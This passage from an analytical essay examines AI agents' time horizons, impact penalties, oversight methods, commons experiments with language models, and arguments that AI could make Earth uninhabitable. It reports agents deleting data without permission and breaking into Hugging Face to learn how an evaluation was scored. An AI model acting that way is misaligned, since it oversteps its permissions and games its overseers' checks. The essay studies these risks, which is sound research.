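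This evidence only partly counts against Thorstad's reply. The models usually followed the rules, so they were not indifferent like the agent in the bit universe. A user's rule about email may also fade more easily than a concern that a model acquired in training, such as not hurting people. Still, an agent that understood a concern did not always act on it hours later. Shen and colleagues cite reports from 2025 and 2026 of agents deleting email without permission, destroying databases and removing files by mistake.

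Some failures are harder to explain as forgetting. In August 2026, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Models capable of doing this could presumably have explained why it was wrong. None of this evidence concerns slow damage to people's health or the environment, where an agent gets less warning and the victims may never complain.

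An agent could also repair harm after causing it. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans for accidents such as installing malicious software. People rated the plans on eight qualities, including whether they avoided new harms. They generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough and gave less weight to long-term considerations. Li and colleagues used these judgments to train a model that ranks an agent's plans. The ranking improved the plans by human standards, but it could also pass on people's preference for quick fixes.

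### How an impact penalty works

An impact penalty is a term added to the objective that charges the agent for changing the world, so that designers don't have to name each harm. The calculation works as follows:

1. Designers choose a baseline for comparison, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing.
2. For each possible action, the agent estimates how far the result would differ from the baseline.
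3. It multiplies this difference by a number λ that the designers have set, and subtracts the result from the action's reward.
4. It takes the action with the best total, including any later rewards and penalties it expects.

The main proposals differ in how they measure the difference from the baseline. Relative reachability, a method from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world after its action with how easily it could reach that state from the baseline. It penalizes the agent for every state that is harder to reach after the action. Parking a truck on a meadow brings a small penalty, because the truck can drive away. The penalty is larger for covering the meadow in concrete, because that makes states with an intact meadow impossible or much harder to reach.

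Turner developed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which is based on which goals the agent could still achieve. It is partly meant to keep mistakes correctable. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a badly written reward, the designers can fix the reward, but that won't repair the equipment.

Alongside the main reward R, the designers write a set of auxiliary rewards for other goals. For each of these, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted total the agent could earn if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. With a₀ as the baseline action, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

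Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) can be the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, a₀), so that doubling every auxiliary reward leaves the result unchanged.

Suppose the factory agent's auxiliary goals are to raise fish in the river and to keep the machines running, and each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Dumping waste lowers the value of the fish goal to 4 and leaves the other at 10. The penalty before scaling is therefore 6. Dividing it by the scale, 20, and multiplying by λ gives a deduction of 0.3λ from the agent's reward. Dumping otherwise raises its reward by 1, so the agent stops dumping once λ is above about 3.3.

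The designers don't have to anticipate specific harms, such as harm to fish. Turner found that agents also became cautious when the auxiliary rewards were random. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Buying the factory next door would make the agent better at many auxiliary goals, so AUP would penalize the purchase too. This discourages the agent from gathering resources it doesn't need.

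However, the penalty measures what the agent can achieve, and people's welfare can change while that stays the same. If the residents fall ill but the river still carries boats and cools machines, an agent whose auxiliary goals don't involve their health may be as able to achieve those goals as before, so the penalty for their illness would be close to zero. Random goals help only if enough of them depend on what people lose.

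### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines which changes the agent is penalized for. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. For example, it would be penalized if a new school opened by the river, which gives it a reason to prevent the opening.

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed penalizing an agent for differences between the actual world and the world as it would have been if the agent had never existed. The agent is then not penalized for the school. But it may have a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose a medical agent earns a reward for curing a patient who would otherwise have died. The patient's survival counts as a difference, so once the agent has its reward, it could lower its penalty by letting the patient die.

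AUP avoids this by comparing each action with taking the baseline action now, from the current state. Harming the cured patient would count as a new change, so the agent would be penalized for it. However, AUP does not penalize the agent for failing to stop a harm it has already set in motion. If the agent opened a valve yesterday, leaving it open today counts as doing nothing. The penalty therefore has to cover all the later effects of opening the valve at the moment the agent opens it.

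Doing nothing can be dangerous, as it would be for a car in moving traffic. Overman and Bayati allow baselines other than inaction, such as the action that scores lowest on some known measure of harm. But designers must then know about the harm, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The penalty's own horizon

An impact penalty also has a time horizon, because the values Qᵢ in AUP are discounted totals of future reward. An effect 50 steps away keeps 0.5% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and 61% at γ = 0.99.

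Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every month the river is clean. If the agent does nothing, the river stays clean forever, which is worth 1/(1−γ). If the agent dumps waste, the river becomes unusable from month 50 onward, which lowers the value by γ⁵⁰/(1−γ). Dividing this loss by the scale gives γ⁵⁰. To stop the agent from dumping waste to save 1, λ must be above about 194 when γ = 0.9, but only above about 1.7 when γ = 0.99.

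An impatient agent with a moderate λ would therefore avoid quick damage but still cause slow damage. Setting λ at 200 wouldn't solve this, because the agent could then do almost nothing that has an immediate effect. Designers could instead calculate the penalty with a higher discount factor than the agent uses for its main reward. They would also have to make sure the agent can predict what happens to the river in month 50, because an effect it doesn't foresee adds nothing to the penalty.

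Discounting can have the opposite effect on relative reachability. In the discounted version, a state that takes N steps to reach counts as γᴺ reachable. If a damaged meadow takes 50 monthly steps to restore, its intact state counts as 0.5% reachable at γ = 0.9, and the agent's penalty is almost as large as if the damage were permanent. At γ = 0.99, the intact state is 61% reachable and the penalty is much smaller. With no discounting, the agent would receive no penalty for damage it could eventually repair, even if the repair took a thousand years and the people who used the meadow were long dead.

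### From small test worlds to current agents

Turner tested AUP in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, and in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells change by fixed rules. In the complex worlds, AUP agents avoided side effects with little overhead and did as well at their tasks as they did without AUP. This shows that the method can work without a list of harms. But these worlds have simple rules and no residents whose health declines over several years.

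Osogami argues that impact measures work only in relatively simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. A gridworld agent can see whether a vase is intact, but an agent that sends emails and runs programs cannot see most of what its actions affect. Osogami notes that there has been little research on impact measures for such cases. The problem is worse for slow harms, which may not be visible to anyone when the agent acts.

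Overman and Bayati name three further limits of AUP. It requires calculating the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the values Qᵢ with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple automatic checks. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the baseline. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do.

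The method also adjusts λ as the agent works:

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ measures the harm from the last action on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes nineteen harmless actions to cancel out one fully harmful one.

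Overman and Bayati prove that average harm is at most α in the long run, whatever situations the agent meets. The proof requires that a high enough λ makes the agent safe. They show that a high enough λ makes the agent always choose the baseline action, so that action has to be safe.

They tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with deliberately harmful aims. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records ethical violations, where the agent committed substantially fewer violations and still earned its rewards. In both tests, the rate of harm closely matched the target. These settings are much closer to the work of current agents than a gridworld is, which partly answers Osogami's objection.

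The method still depends on seeing harm soon after the action that caused it. Suppose the factory agent dumps waste every month and α is 0.05. Nobody is ill for the first thirty months, so each month looks harmless and λ falls by 0.05η a month. By the time the first residents become ill, λ has fallen by 1.5η and thirty months of waste are in the water. The guarantee also covers only the average harm. Because ℓ can't go above 1, a disaster counts no more than any other action with the maximum score.

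As with MONA, the overseers can miss the danger. If none of them knows that people drink from the river, dumping may carry no penalty.

### Agents that are unsure what people value

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that we have very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly for machines that act in the real world. He proposes giving up fixed objectives altogether and building machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from what people say and do. Such a machine needs no separate penalty because it generally avoids changing things whose value it is uncertain about, which Russell calls "minimally invasive" behaviour.

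If an agent is unsure whether people care about a harm its objective omits, it gives that harm some weight, and the discount rate then affects its decision. Suppose the factory agent thinks there is a 50% chance that people would count an illness downstream as a loss of 5 units, and a 50% chance that they don't care. At γ = 0.99 per month, the expected loss from an illness in thirty months is 0.5 × 3.7 = 1.85 units, so the agent won't dump waste to save 1 unit. At γ = 0.9, the expected loss is only about 0.1 units, so it dumps the waste. The agent could also ask the residents whether they care, if an answer would be worth the delay.

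Russell acknowledges several open problems. People's choices don't always reflect their preferences, and one person's interests can conflict with another's. Preferences also change over time, so a machine with a long horizon has to decide whether to serve people as they are now or as they will be years later. It might also gradually change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

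The benefits he describes also depend on the machine's initial beliefs. If it starts out certain that nobody cares about the river, it again assigns the illness an expected loss of zero at every discount rate, and no evidence about what people want will change that.

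## Environmental damage that reaches the agent's own resources

A patient agent has more reason than an impatient one to look after the land, water and animals it depends on, even if its objective doesn't mention them. Whether this also protects people depends on what else the agent could do to secure its own supplies.

### When it pays to use up a living resource

Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, worked out when a profit-maximising owner would hunt a species to extinction. The owner in this model has the animals to itself, so it has no need to catch them before a rival does. It still does best by killing them all if two conditions hold:

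- The discount rate is sufficiently higher than the fastest rate at which the population can reproduce.
- The owner can make an immediate profit on the last remaining animals.

An owner who leaves an animal alive earns a return through its offspring. If the population grows by at most 5% a year and the owner discounts at 10%, that return is always too low to justify waiting to harvest the animal.

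In a simple version, catching animals costs nothing, and the population's growth rate falls steadily as the population approaches K, the most its habitat can support. The best number to keep is then (K/2)(1 − i/G), where i is the discount rate and G is the highest growth rate. An owner that doesn't discount keeps half of K, the level at which the population adds the most animals each year. If G is 5%, a discount rate of 2.5% reduces the best number to a quarter of K, and a rate of 5% or more reduces it to zero.

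Animals get harder to find as they become scarce, so leaving some alive makes the others cheaper to catch. Killing them all is therefore the most profitable choice only if the discount rate exceeds the population's growth rate by some margin. If the last whales cost more to find than they sell for, hunting stops before they are all dead.

The same reasoning applies to any stock that yields an income. Suppose an agent owns a lake whose fish would bring in 100 if it sold them all now, or 5 a year forever if it sold only the yearly growth. At a discount rate of 3% (γ ≈ 0.97), the yearly income is worth 5/0.03 ≈ 167, so the agent keeps the fish. At 10% (γ ≈ 0.91), it is worth only 50, so the agent sells them all. The two plans are worth the same at 5%, so the agent would keep the fish at Stern's rate of 1.4% but sell them all at Nordhaus's 5.5%.

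Here, a machine without a human lifespan could do less damage than a person. An agent with no pure time preference and a 1% chance of being replaced each year would preserve a lake that many human investors would empty, which would benefit the people who live around it.

But even an extremely patient agent will preserve a slow-growing population only if it has no faster-growing investment for the proceeds of selling it. Suppose the agent could sell the fish for 100 and buy computers that earn 10 a year, after paying for their own replacement. That is more than the 5 a year it would earn by keeping the fish, so it would sell whatever its discount factor.

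Whether extinction is the best plan can also depend on the initial size of the stock. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied owners whose benefit does not rise in proportion to the harvest. They found that when the interest rate is above the species' growth potential, extinction is the best plan only if the initial stock is small. An owner with a large stock may already be able to harvest about as much as it can use, so it gains little by taking the rest. The factory agent has no such limit, because every extra batch adds the same reward.

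### A filter for the river or a coating for the pipes

Pollution can also reduce an agent's income. Suppose an AI system runs a plant, and its objective counts only the plant's earnings. A filter that costs 5 a year would keep the river clean. Without it, pollutants build up in the water that cools the plant, and from year 20 on, corrosion costs the plant 30 a year. The agent has to decide now whether to use the filter, because nobody can remove the pollutants later.

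Over an endless future, the total discounted cost is 5/(1−γ) for the filter and 30γ²⁰/(1−γ) for the corrosion. The filter is worth buying only if γ²⁰ is more than 5/30, so γ must exceed about 0.914. An agent with an effective horizon of less than about 12 years doesn't buy the filter and lets the river deteriorate.

If the pollution harms only people and nobody responds, the 30 becomes 0 and the filter isn't worth buying at any γ. The patient agent keeps the water clean for the people downstream only because the plant uses the same river.

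The agent might instead be able to coat its pipes for a single payment of 40 today. The coating would stop the corrosion but would not protect the river.

| γ per year | Cost of the filter | Cost of polluting without the coating | Cost of polluting with the coating | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 36 | 40 | Pollute and accept the corrosion |
| 0.95 | 100 | 215 | 40 | Pollute and coat the pipes |
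| 0.99 | 500 | 2,454 | 40 | Pollute and coat the pipes |

The agent now never buys the filter, whatever its discount factor. Below γ = 0.875, the filter is cheaper than the coating, but accepting the corrosion is cheaper still. Above about 0.903, the agent coats its pipes and keeps polluting.

More patience doesn't lead the agent to choose the filter, because the further ahead it looks, the more yearly filter payments it weighs against the one-time expense of the coating. At γ = 0.95 it would pay up to 100 for a coating rather than choose the filter, and at γ = 0.99 up to 500. If it could wait until year 20 to coat the pipes, the coating would cost only about 14 in today's terms at γ = 0.95.

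A patient agent therefore protects people only while that is the cheapest way to protect itself. A human manager who lived by the river would have a reason to buy the filter even if a coating protected the plant, because the manager's family would drink the water. An AI system has no such reason unless its objective gives it one. If the damage affected the plant by harming its workers, the agent could also avoid that loss by replacing them with machines.

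Some costs are harder to avoid in this way. If a court would charge the plant 30 a year from year 20 on for making residents ill, coating the pipes would not reduce the bill. The filter would again be worth buying above γ = 0.914, unless the agent could hide the source of the waste for less than the filter costs.

### What an intact environment is worth to an agent

An agent may also have reason to preserve things it doesn't need now, because it might need them later. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent moving through a room with a vase. Their results suggest that the best policies for most goals do not break the vase immediately, because the agent can still break it later but could not repair it once broken.

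The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Whenever a set of rewards makes breaking the vase the best action, swapping the rewards of the broken-vase states with those of matching whole-vase states makes leaving it alone best. Because the agent has more options with the vase whole, at least half of all such rearrangements favour leaving it alone. The result holds at every discount factor, so it applies to impatient agents too.

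Suppose that draining a wetland would earn an agent 10 now, but there is a 5% chance that in ten years the agent will need something from it worth 400. The expected value of keeping the wetland is 0.05 × 400 × γ¹⁰ = 20γ¹⁰, which is more than 10 if the yearly discount factor γ is above about 0.933. An agent with a γ above that has a reason to keep the wetland even if it doesn't care about the birds or the people who fish there, because it is unsure what it will need and couldn't rebuild the wetland afterward.

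This argument has the same weakness as the argument for the filter. If the agent could collect seeds and genetic samples for 1 and get the same benefit from them later, it would do better at any γ to collect them and drain the wetland than to keep the wetland. But samples would not hold back a flood or clean the plant's cooling water, so the option value of a working ecosystem is harder to replace than that of a single species.

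The vase result also has three limits. It applies only to the agent's immediate action, and a policy that spares the vase today may break it tomorrow. It requires the states that the two actions lead to to match closely, a condition that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. And it counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers choose rewards for a purpose. An objective that rewards only the number of batches can easily be one of the minority that favour dumping.

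Damaging the environment can also create options. A mine destroys a hillside but supplies metal for thousands of uses, so an agent that wants to keep its options open may prefer the mine to the intact hillside. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### Language models sharing a fishery, a pasture or a river

Experiments with language models test whether agents preserve a resource they depend on. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of these, GovSim, a simulation built around three shared resources. In the fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at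 most 12 months.

The same arithmetic applies to the pasture and the river. Shepherds decide how many sheep to graze, and factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, with each pallet polluting 1% of the river. The pollution matters because it limits what the factories can produce later, and the scores don't include harm to anyone downstream.

Five agents can each take 10 tons every month without shrinking the stock. If they empty the lake in the first month instead, they each get 20 tons and nothing afterward. If the fishery could go on indefinitely, a group deciding together would prefer the steady catch at any monthly γ above 0.5, so even a group that discounts heavily could prefer it. An agent deciding alone has more to gain from overfishing. If the other four take 10 tons each, it can take the remaining 60, and it does better by holding back only if its γ is above about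 0.83.

Piatti and colleagues' main results cover 13 models, each run five times in each of the three scenarios. Eight of the models never kept the resource going for 12 months, and most of those eight typically lost it in the first month.

| Model | Runs that ended in collapse |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 60% |
| Qwen-110B | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 93% |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B | 100% |

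Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the models' inability to work out how greedy choices affect the group in the long term. A prompting test supports this explanation, because agents kept the resource going significantly longer when they were told what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. The prompt included this calculation but no instruction to value the future more. Overuse also fell by 21% when the agents could talk to each other.

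The agents' agreements were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a sustainable pattern before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the experiment, with only three runs for each setup. It confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the reminder, while small ones failed without it. It also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini in the same groups, and found that strong models could lead weak ones to behave more sustainably. The greedy newcomer shows that an agent can also lead others to behave less sustainably.

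Prompting agents to look ahead may also help. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved a shared resource better than myopic ones.

### An energy reserve that its users emptied

Newer models can still ruin a resource they need. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model keep four electricity users supplied. Each user had spare power by day, ran short at night, and could draw on a shared reserve. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full and hardly at all when it was nearly empty. The agents could not communicate. They were told to keep their own supply going and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce everyone's later capacity.

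The four users together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve. The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refilled, so that demand was below, equal to, or above the maximum it could replace in a round. When demand exceeded that maximum, the agents could still keep the reserve healthy by switching off some equipment or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Each run lasted 24 rounds, and the agents did not know when it would end.

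The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over the run. A score of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half full, and 1 would mean it was always empty. The last two rows are calculations for self-interested users who know how the reserve works.

| Who used the reserve | Demand equal to the fastest refill | Demand 10% above it | Demand 20% above it |
|---|---|---|---|
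| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Calculated users, γ = 0.90 per round | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Calculated users, γ = 0.95 per round | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the highest level of demand, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. This left the agents themselves short of power, and more than 93% of the emergency power they had to take from the public grid came in the second half of the run.

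The calculated users value a full reserve only for the electricity it will supply, which was enough for them to preserve it at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.90, four users acting separately drained the reserve, while a single planner serving all four preserved it. As in the fishery, a group needs more patience to preserve a resource when each member decides alone.

The agents' results resemble those of impatient users, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn against inferring a discount factor from them. Poor planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same results. More reasoning cut Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.10 but did not significantly change GPT's or Grok's. Two of the three models are smaller members of their model families, so the collapse rate may not hold for the strongest current systems.

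The experiment is also relevant to proposals to make agents safer by keeping them short-sighted. A short horizon can stop one agent from carrying out a long scheme, which is how MONA is meant to work, but many short-sighted agents can together drain a resource they all need. Under MONA, an overseer could refuse to approve heavy withdrawals, provided it looked at the whole group's use and not just one agent's request.

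An agent can preserve a resource without leaving any of it for others. In one condition of the fishery in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the lake's capacity shrinks until it can yield only 28 units a round. Each of the five agents needs 7 units a round, and an agent that cannot cover its needs drops out permanently. Without supplies from elsewhere, the lake can support only four agents indefinitely. A patient agent that shared such a lake with people would have a strong reason to prevent overfishing, and it could do so by keeping the people away from the fish.

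### Agents that keep consuming past their target

An agent can mismanage a resource even when it has no rivals and its instructions fully describe the objective. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in four simple simulations lasting 100 steps, with ten trials of each. The models chose how much to consume or harvest at each step and saw the results of their earlier choices.

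*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, describes a simulation in which a model harvested food that regrew more slowly when less was left. Neither of the two models tested found a steady, efficient harvest. GPT-4o mini took too little and fell into repeating patterns, such as harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units over and over while the food stayed at its maximum. According to the paper's summary, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth, but never used up all the food.

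The models did well when they had to keep one quantity near a target, but they often failed with two, usually after a period of doing the task correctly. In one trial, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption of one resource by 5 units at almost every step until it was taking 325 at a time. The quantity finished almost 11,000 above its target of 100.

In another simulation, the model divided up to ten units per step between two goods, and each extra unit of a good brought less benefit than the last. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, but from step 11 to the end it put all ten units into the same good. It finished with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. A hint about balancing the two improved the results but did not prevent every failure.

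A high discount rate would not explain this behaviour. The model's reward fell as soon as it overshot a target, so even an agent optimising only for the next step should have stopped. The objective also accounted for the harm. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or defaulting to maximising one thing, but they don't know which. They published selected failures without an overall failure rate.

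Both models date from 2024, so the trials are weak evidence about how often current agents would do the same. But they show that a developer can't rely on an agent's self-interest to protect even the resources it needs. A 20-step test would have missed the failure that began at step 67 of one trial, and an agent that runs a fishery for years will take far more than 100 steps.

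## What machines need from the environment and what people need

An agent's need for clean water or plentiful fish protects people only where people need the same things. A human decision-maker's needs overlap almost completely with other people's. The owner of a mine breathes the air around it and may have children who will drink from the river for decades. An AI system running the mine would not breathe or have children, so it would lack these reasons to keep the air and water clean.

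How much a human owner's own need for clean air and water restrains them depends on their share of the harm. If the owner's family makes up 4 of the 10,000 people who drink from a river, it bears 0.04% of the harm from poisoning it, and it can avoid even that by buying bottled water. It can't avoid damage to the atmosphere in the same way, so bodily needs restrain decision-makers most when damage is global. A body also gives early warning, because an owner who gets headaches from fumes notices at once, while an AI system learns about the fumes only if it has a sensor or somebody tells it. But an AI system whose objective counted everyone on the river would give their illness far more weight than the owner's self-interest does.

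### What people and computers can withstand

| Condition | People | Computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | The body's core must stay within a few degrees of 37 °C | Data centres usually supply air at 18 to 27 °C, but ordinary chips work from 0 to 70 °C and industrial ones from −40 to 85 °C |
| Oxygen | Air is 21% oxygen, and people faint at around 10% | Needs none |
| Humidity | Sweat can't cool the body in air that is too hot and humid | Damp air causes corrosion and short circuits, and very dry air lets static build up |
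| Toxins | Lead, carbon monoxide and pesticides do harm at low doses | Those do no harm, but salt and sulphur gases corrode circuits |
| Disease | Viruses, bacteria and fungi | Malicious software, and faults that identical machines share |

Machines are more fragile than people in some ways. Hydrogen sulphide can corrode copper circuits at a few parts per billion, while workplace limits for people are about a thousand times higher. But engineers can seal computers away from whatever harms them. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a nitrogen-filled steel tube on the seabed off Scotland for two years. In 2020 it reported that they had failed at an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land, and it suspected that much of the difference came from the lack of oxygen and of people bumping into things. Sealing eight billion people and their farms away from a damaged environment would be a much larger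 job.

### What data centres still depend on

Computers need electricity, cooling and replacement parts. A large data centre can draw as much electricity as a city and turns nearly all of it into heat, which many sites remove by evaporating fresh water. Its chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, and replacing them takes mines, chemical plants and chip factories in many countries. People still do much of the work of building, repairing and supplying these facilities.

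Meeting these needs can harm people nearby without harming the machines. The Nation (2025) reported that three gas plants with a planned life of 30 years will power a Meta data centre in Louisiana, and that electricity for data centres is about 48% more carbon-intensive than the US average. The article describes neighbours dying of heat. A hotter summer raises the data centre's cooling bill, but the servers keep running. People made these decisions even though they share the climate.

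As long as machines depend on human labour, a patient agent has a reason to keep its workers healthy, along with the farmers and doctors who support them. This protects only the people the agent needs, and only until it can replace them. Robots are a one-time expense that saves yearly payments for labour, so a more patient agent would pay more for them.

### The human fragility argument

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) contains the best-known general argument based on this difference in needs. The argument concerns what the paper calls "prepotent" AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop or reverse. Such a system need not be more intelligent than people in every way, just as a virus can kill a much more complex animal simply by copying itself faster than the immune system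 can respond.

The argument has three steps:

1. People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and suitable temperatures, air pressure and radiation levels. Machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
2. A prepotent system would, by definition, change the Earth on a global scale, and people could not stop the changes from building up.
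3. Any particular route to disaster may be unlikely, but there are many conditions to violate, and violating one is enough.

The third step relies on probability. If ten conditions each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real chances may not be independent, since a system that took care to preserve the oxygen would probably preserve the water too.

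Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent system would probably make the Earth unsurvivable if nobody had worked to make it safe. They compare picking such a system at random to picking a planet at random, since most planets would kill an unprotected person. This comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because developers don't pick AI systems at random, and a system's first factories would stand on a planet that already suits people. If oxygen damaged the machines, sealing a building would also take far less effort than changing the atmosphere.

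Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but they don't estimate how much would be enough. They cite research suggesting that accidents are normal in complex, tightly connected systems, and also research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident.

An agent's time horizon and its physical needs both affect how it treats slow environmental changes. Suppose an industry removed 0.1% of the remaining oxygen each year. Oxygen would fall from 21% of the air to 10% in about 740 years. A person who cared equally about all their descendants would have a reason to stop this now, but an equally patient machine would have one only if its objective gave weight to people or it needed the oxygen for something.

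### Landry's argument from artificial and organic life

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that artificial general intelligence will eventually kill all organic life, however carefully people design it. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises his argument. Carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500 °C and silicon-based ones between 500 and 3,000 °C, so machines that make more machines need heat, pressures and materials that are dangerous to living things. Machines would also do better with less oxygen, because it causes rust. Organic life and machines could therefore coexist only if a barrier separated them.

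Only the machines would be strong enough to maintain that barrier, and Landry thinks it would have to hold perfectly for ever, because even a brief gap could let self-copying machines through. He divides everything people could trade for its upkeep into physical labour, intelligence and reproduction. Machines would be better at the first two and have no use for the third, so they would have no reason to keep people safe.

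The temperature ranges are weaker evidence than they seem, because they describe how materials react during manufacturing, and chip factories already contain very hot furnaces in buildings where people work. Finished machines run better in the cold, according to a note in the summary itself. A gap in a barrier need not be fatal if someone can repair it. A barrier with a one in a million chance of failing each year would fail eventually, but people could expect to live behind it for about a million years.

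A commenter on the summary raised the more basic objection that the argument assumes machines will protect people only in exchange for something, when the question at issue is whether developers can build a machine that values people for their own sake. According to a reply to her, two agents' aims stay aligned only as far as their metabolisms do, because every choice depends on getting energy and materials from the environment. The summary's example of people outcompeting chimpanzees for resources is evidence that a shared metabolism is not enough to keep aims aligned, but the summary gives no comparable evidence that a shared metabolism is necessary.

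### Industry that no longer needs people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which ordinary commercial competition causes harm without a hostile machine. Software becomes able to manage a company better than its managers can, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

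For years the web of companies supplies people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that it is doing any harm. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too important to daily life to shut down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't.

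Critch tells several versions of the story, in which companies automate engineers before managers, or banks keep up with the new economy instead of falling behind. All the versions end the same way because competition drives each of them. Shutting down one company, or giving it a better objective, would let its rivals take its place. The companies' own discount rates also matter little, because a far-sighted company that slowed down to protect the water would lose its market to one that didn't.

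One objection is that these companies have owners, and an AI system that served its owners faithfully would not let them suffocate. Critch replies to a version of this in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (2024). He expects 1% to 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines, and thinks they would gain power as the economy moved in that direction. He put the chance of extinction through this gradual process at 50%, in addition to a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first very capable systems. He proposes strengthening industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses keep an interest in human survival.

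These are personal estimates, and commenters disputed the reasoning. One pointed out that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so the hard part may be agreeing that the danger is real. Another asked how people could keep regulations in their favour once they had no economic or military power to enforce them.

*Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* argues that running out of resources is thousands of years away and unlikely to cause extinction, partly because farmers can replace lost topsoil with fertiliser and irrigation. This argument depends on an economy somewhat like today's. A supply that would last 1,000 years at the present rate of use would last about 61 years if use doubled every ten years, and about nine years if it doubled every year.

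### Heat from industrial growth

Very fast growth could make Earth uninhabitable through heat alone, because almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If industry released heat equal to a tenth of that sunlight, it would release 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 600 times what people use now.

- **Growth required.** This is 600 times present energy use. Nine doublings multiply use by 512, so it takes a little over nine.
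- **Warming.** Earth would have to radiate 10% more heat into space to balance the extra input. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature would rise by a factor of 1.1^(1/4), or about 1.024. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at about 255 kelvin (−18 °C), and 2.4% of 255 is about 6 °C.

The final warming would probably be much larger, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The extra heat comes to about 24 watts per square metre, more than six times the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Scientists expect such a doubling to warm the planet by about 3 °C once feedbacks like this one have acted.

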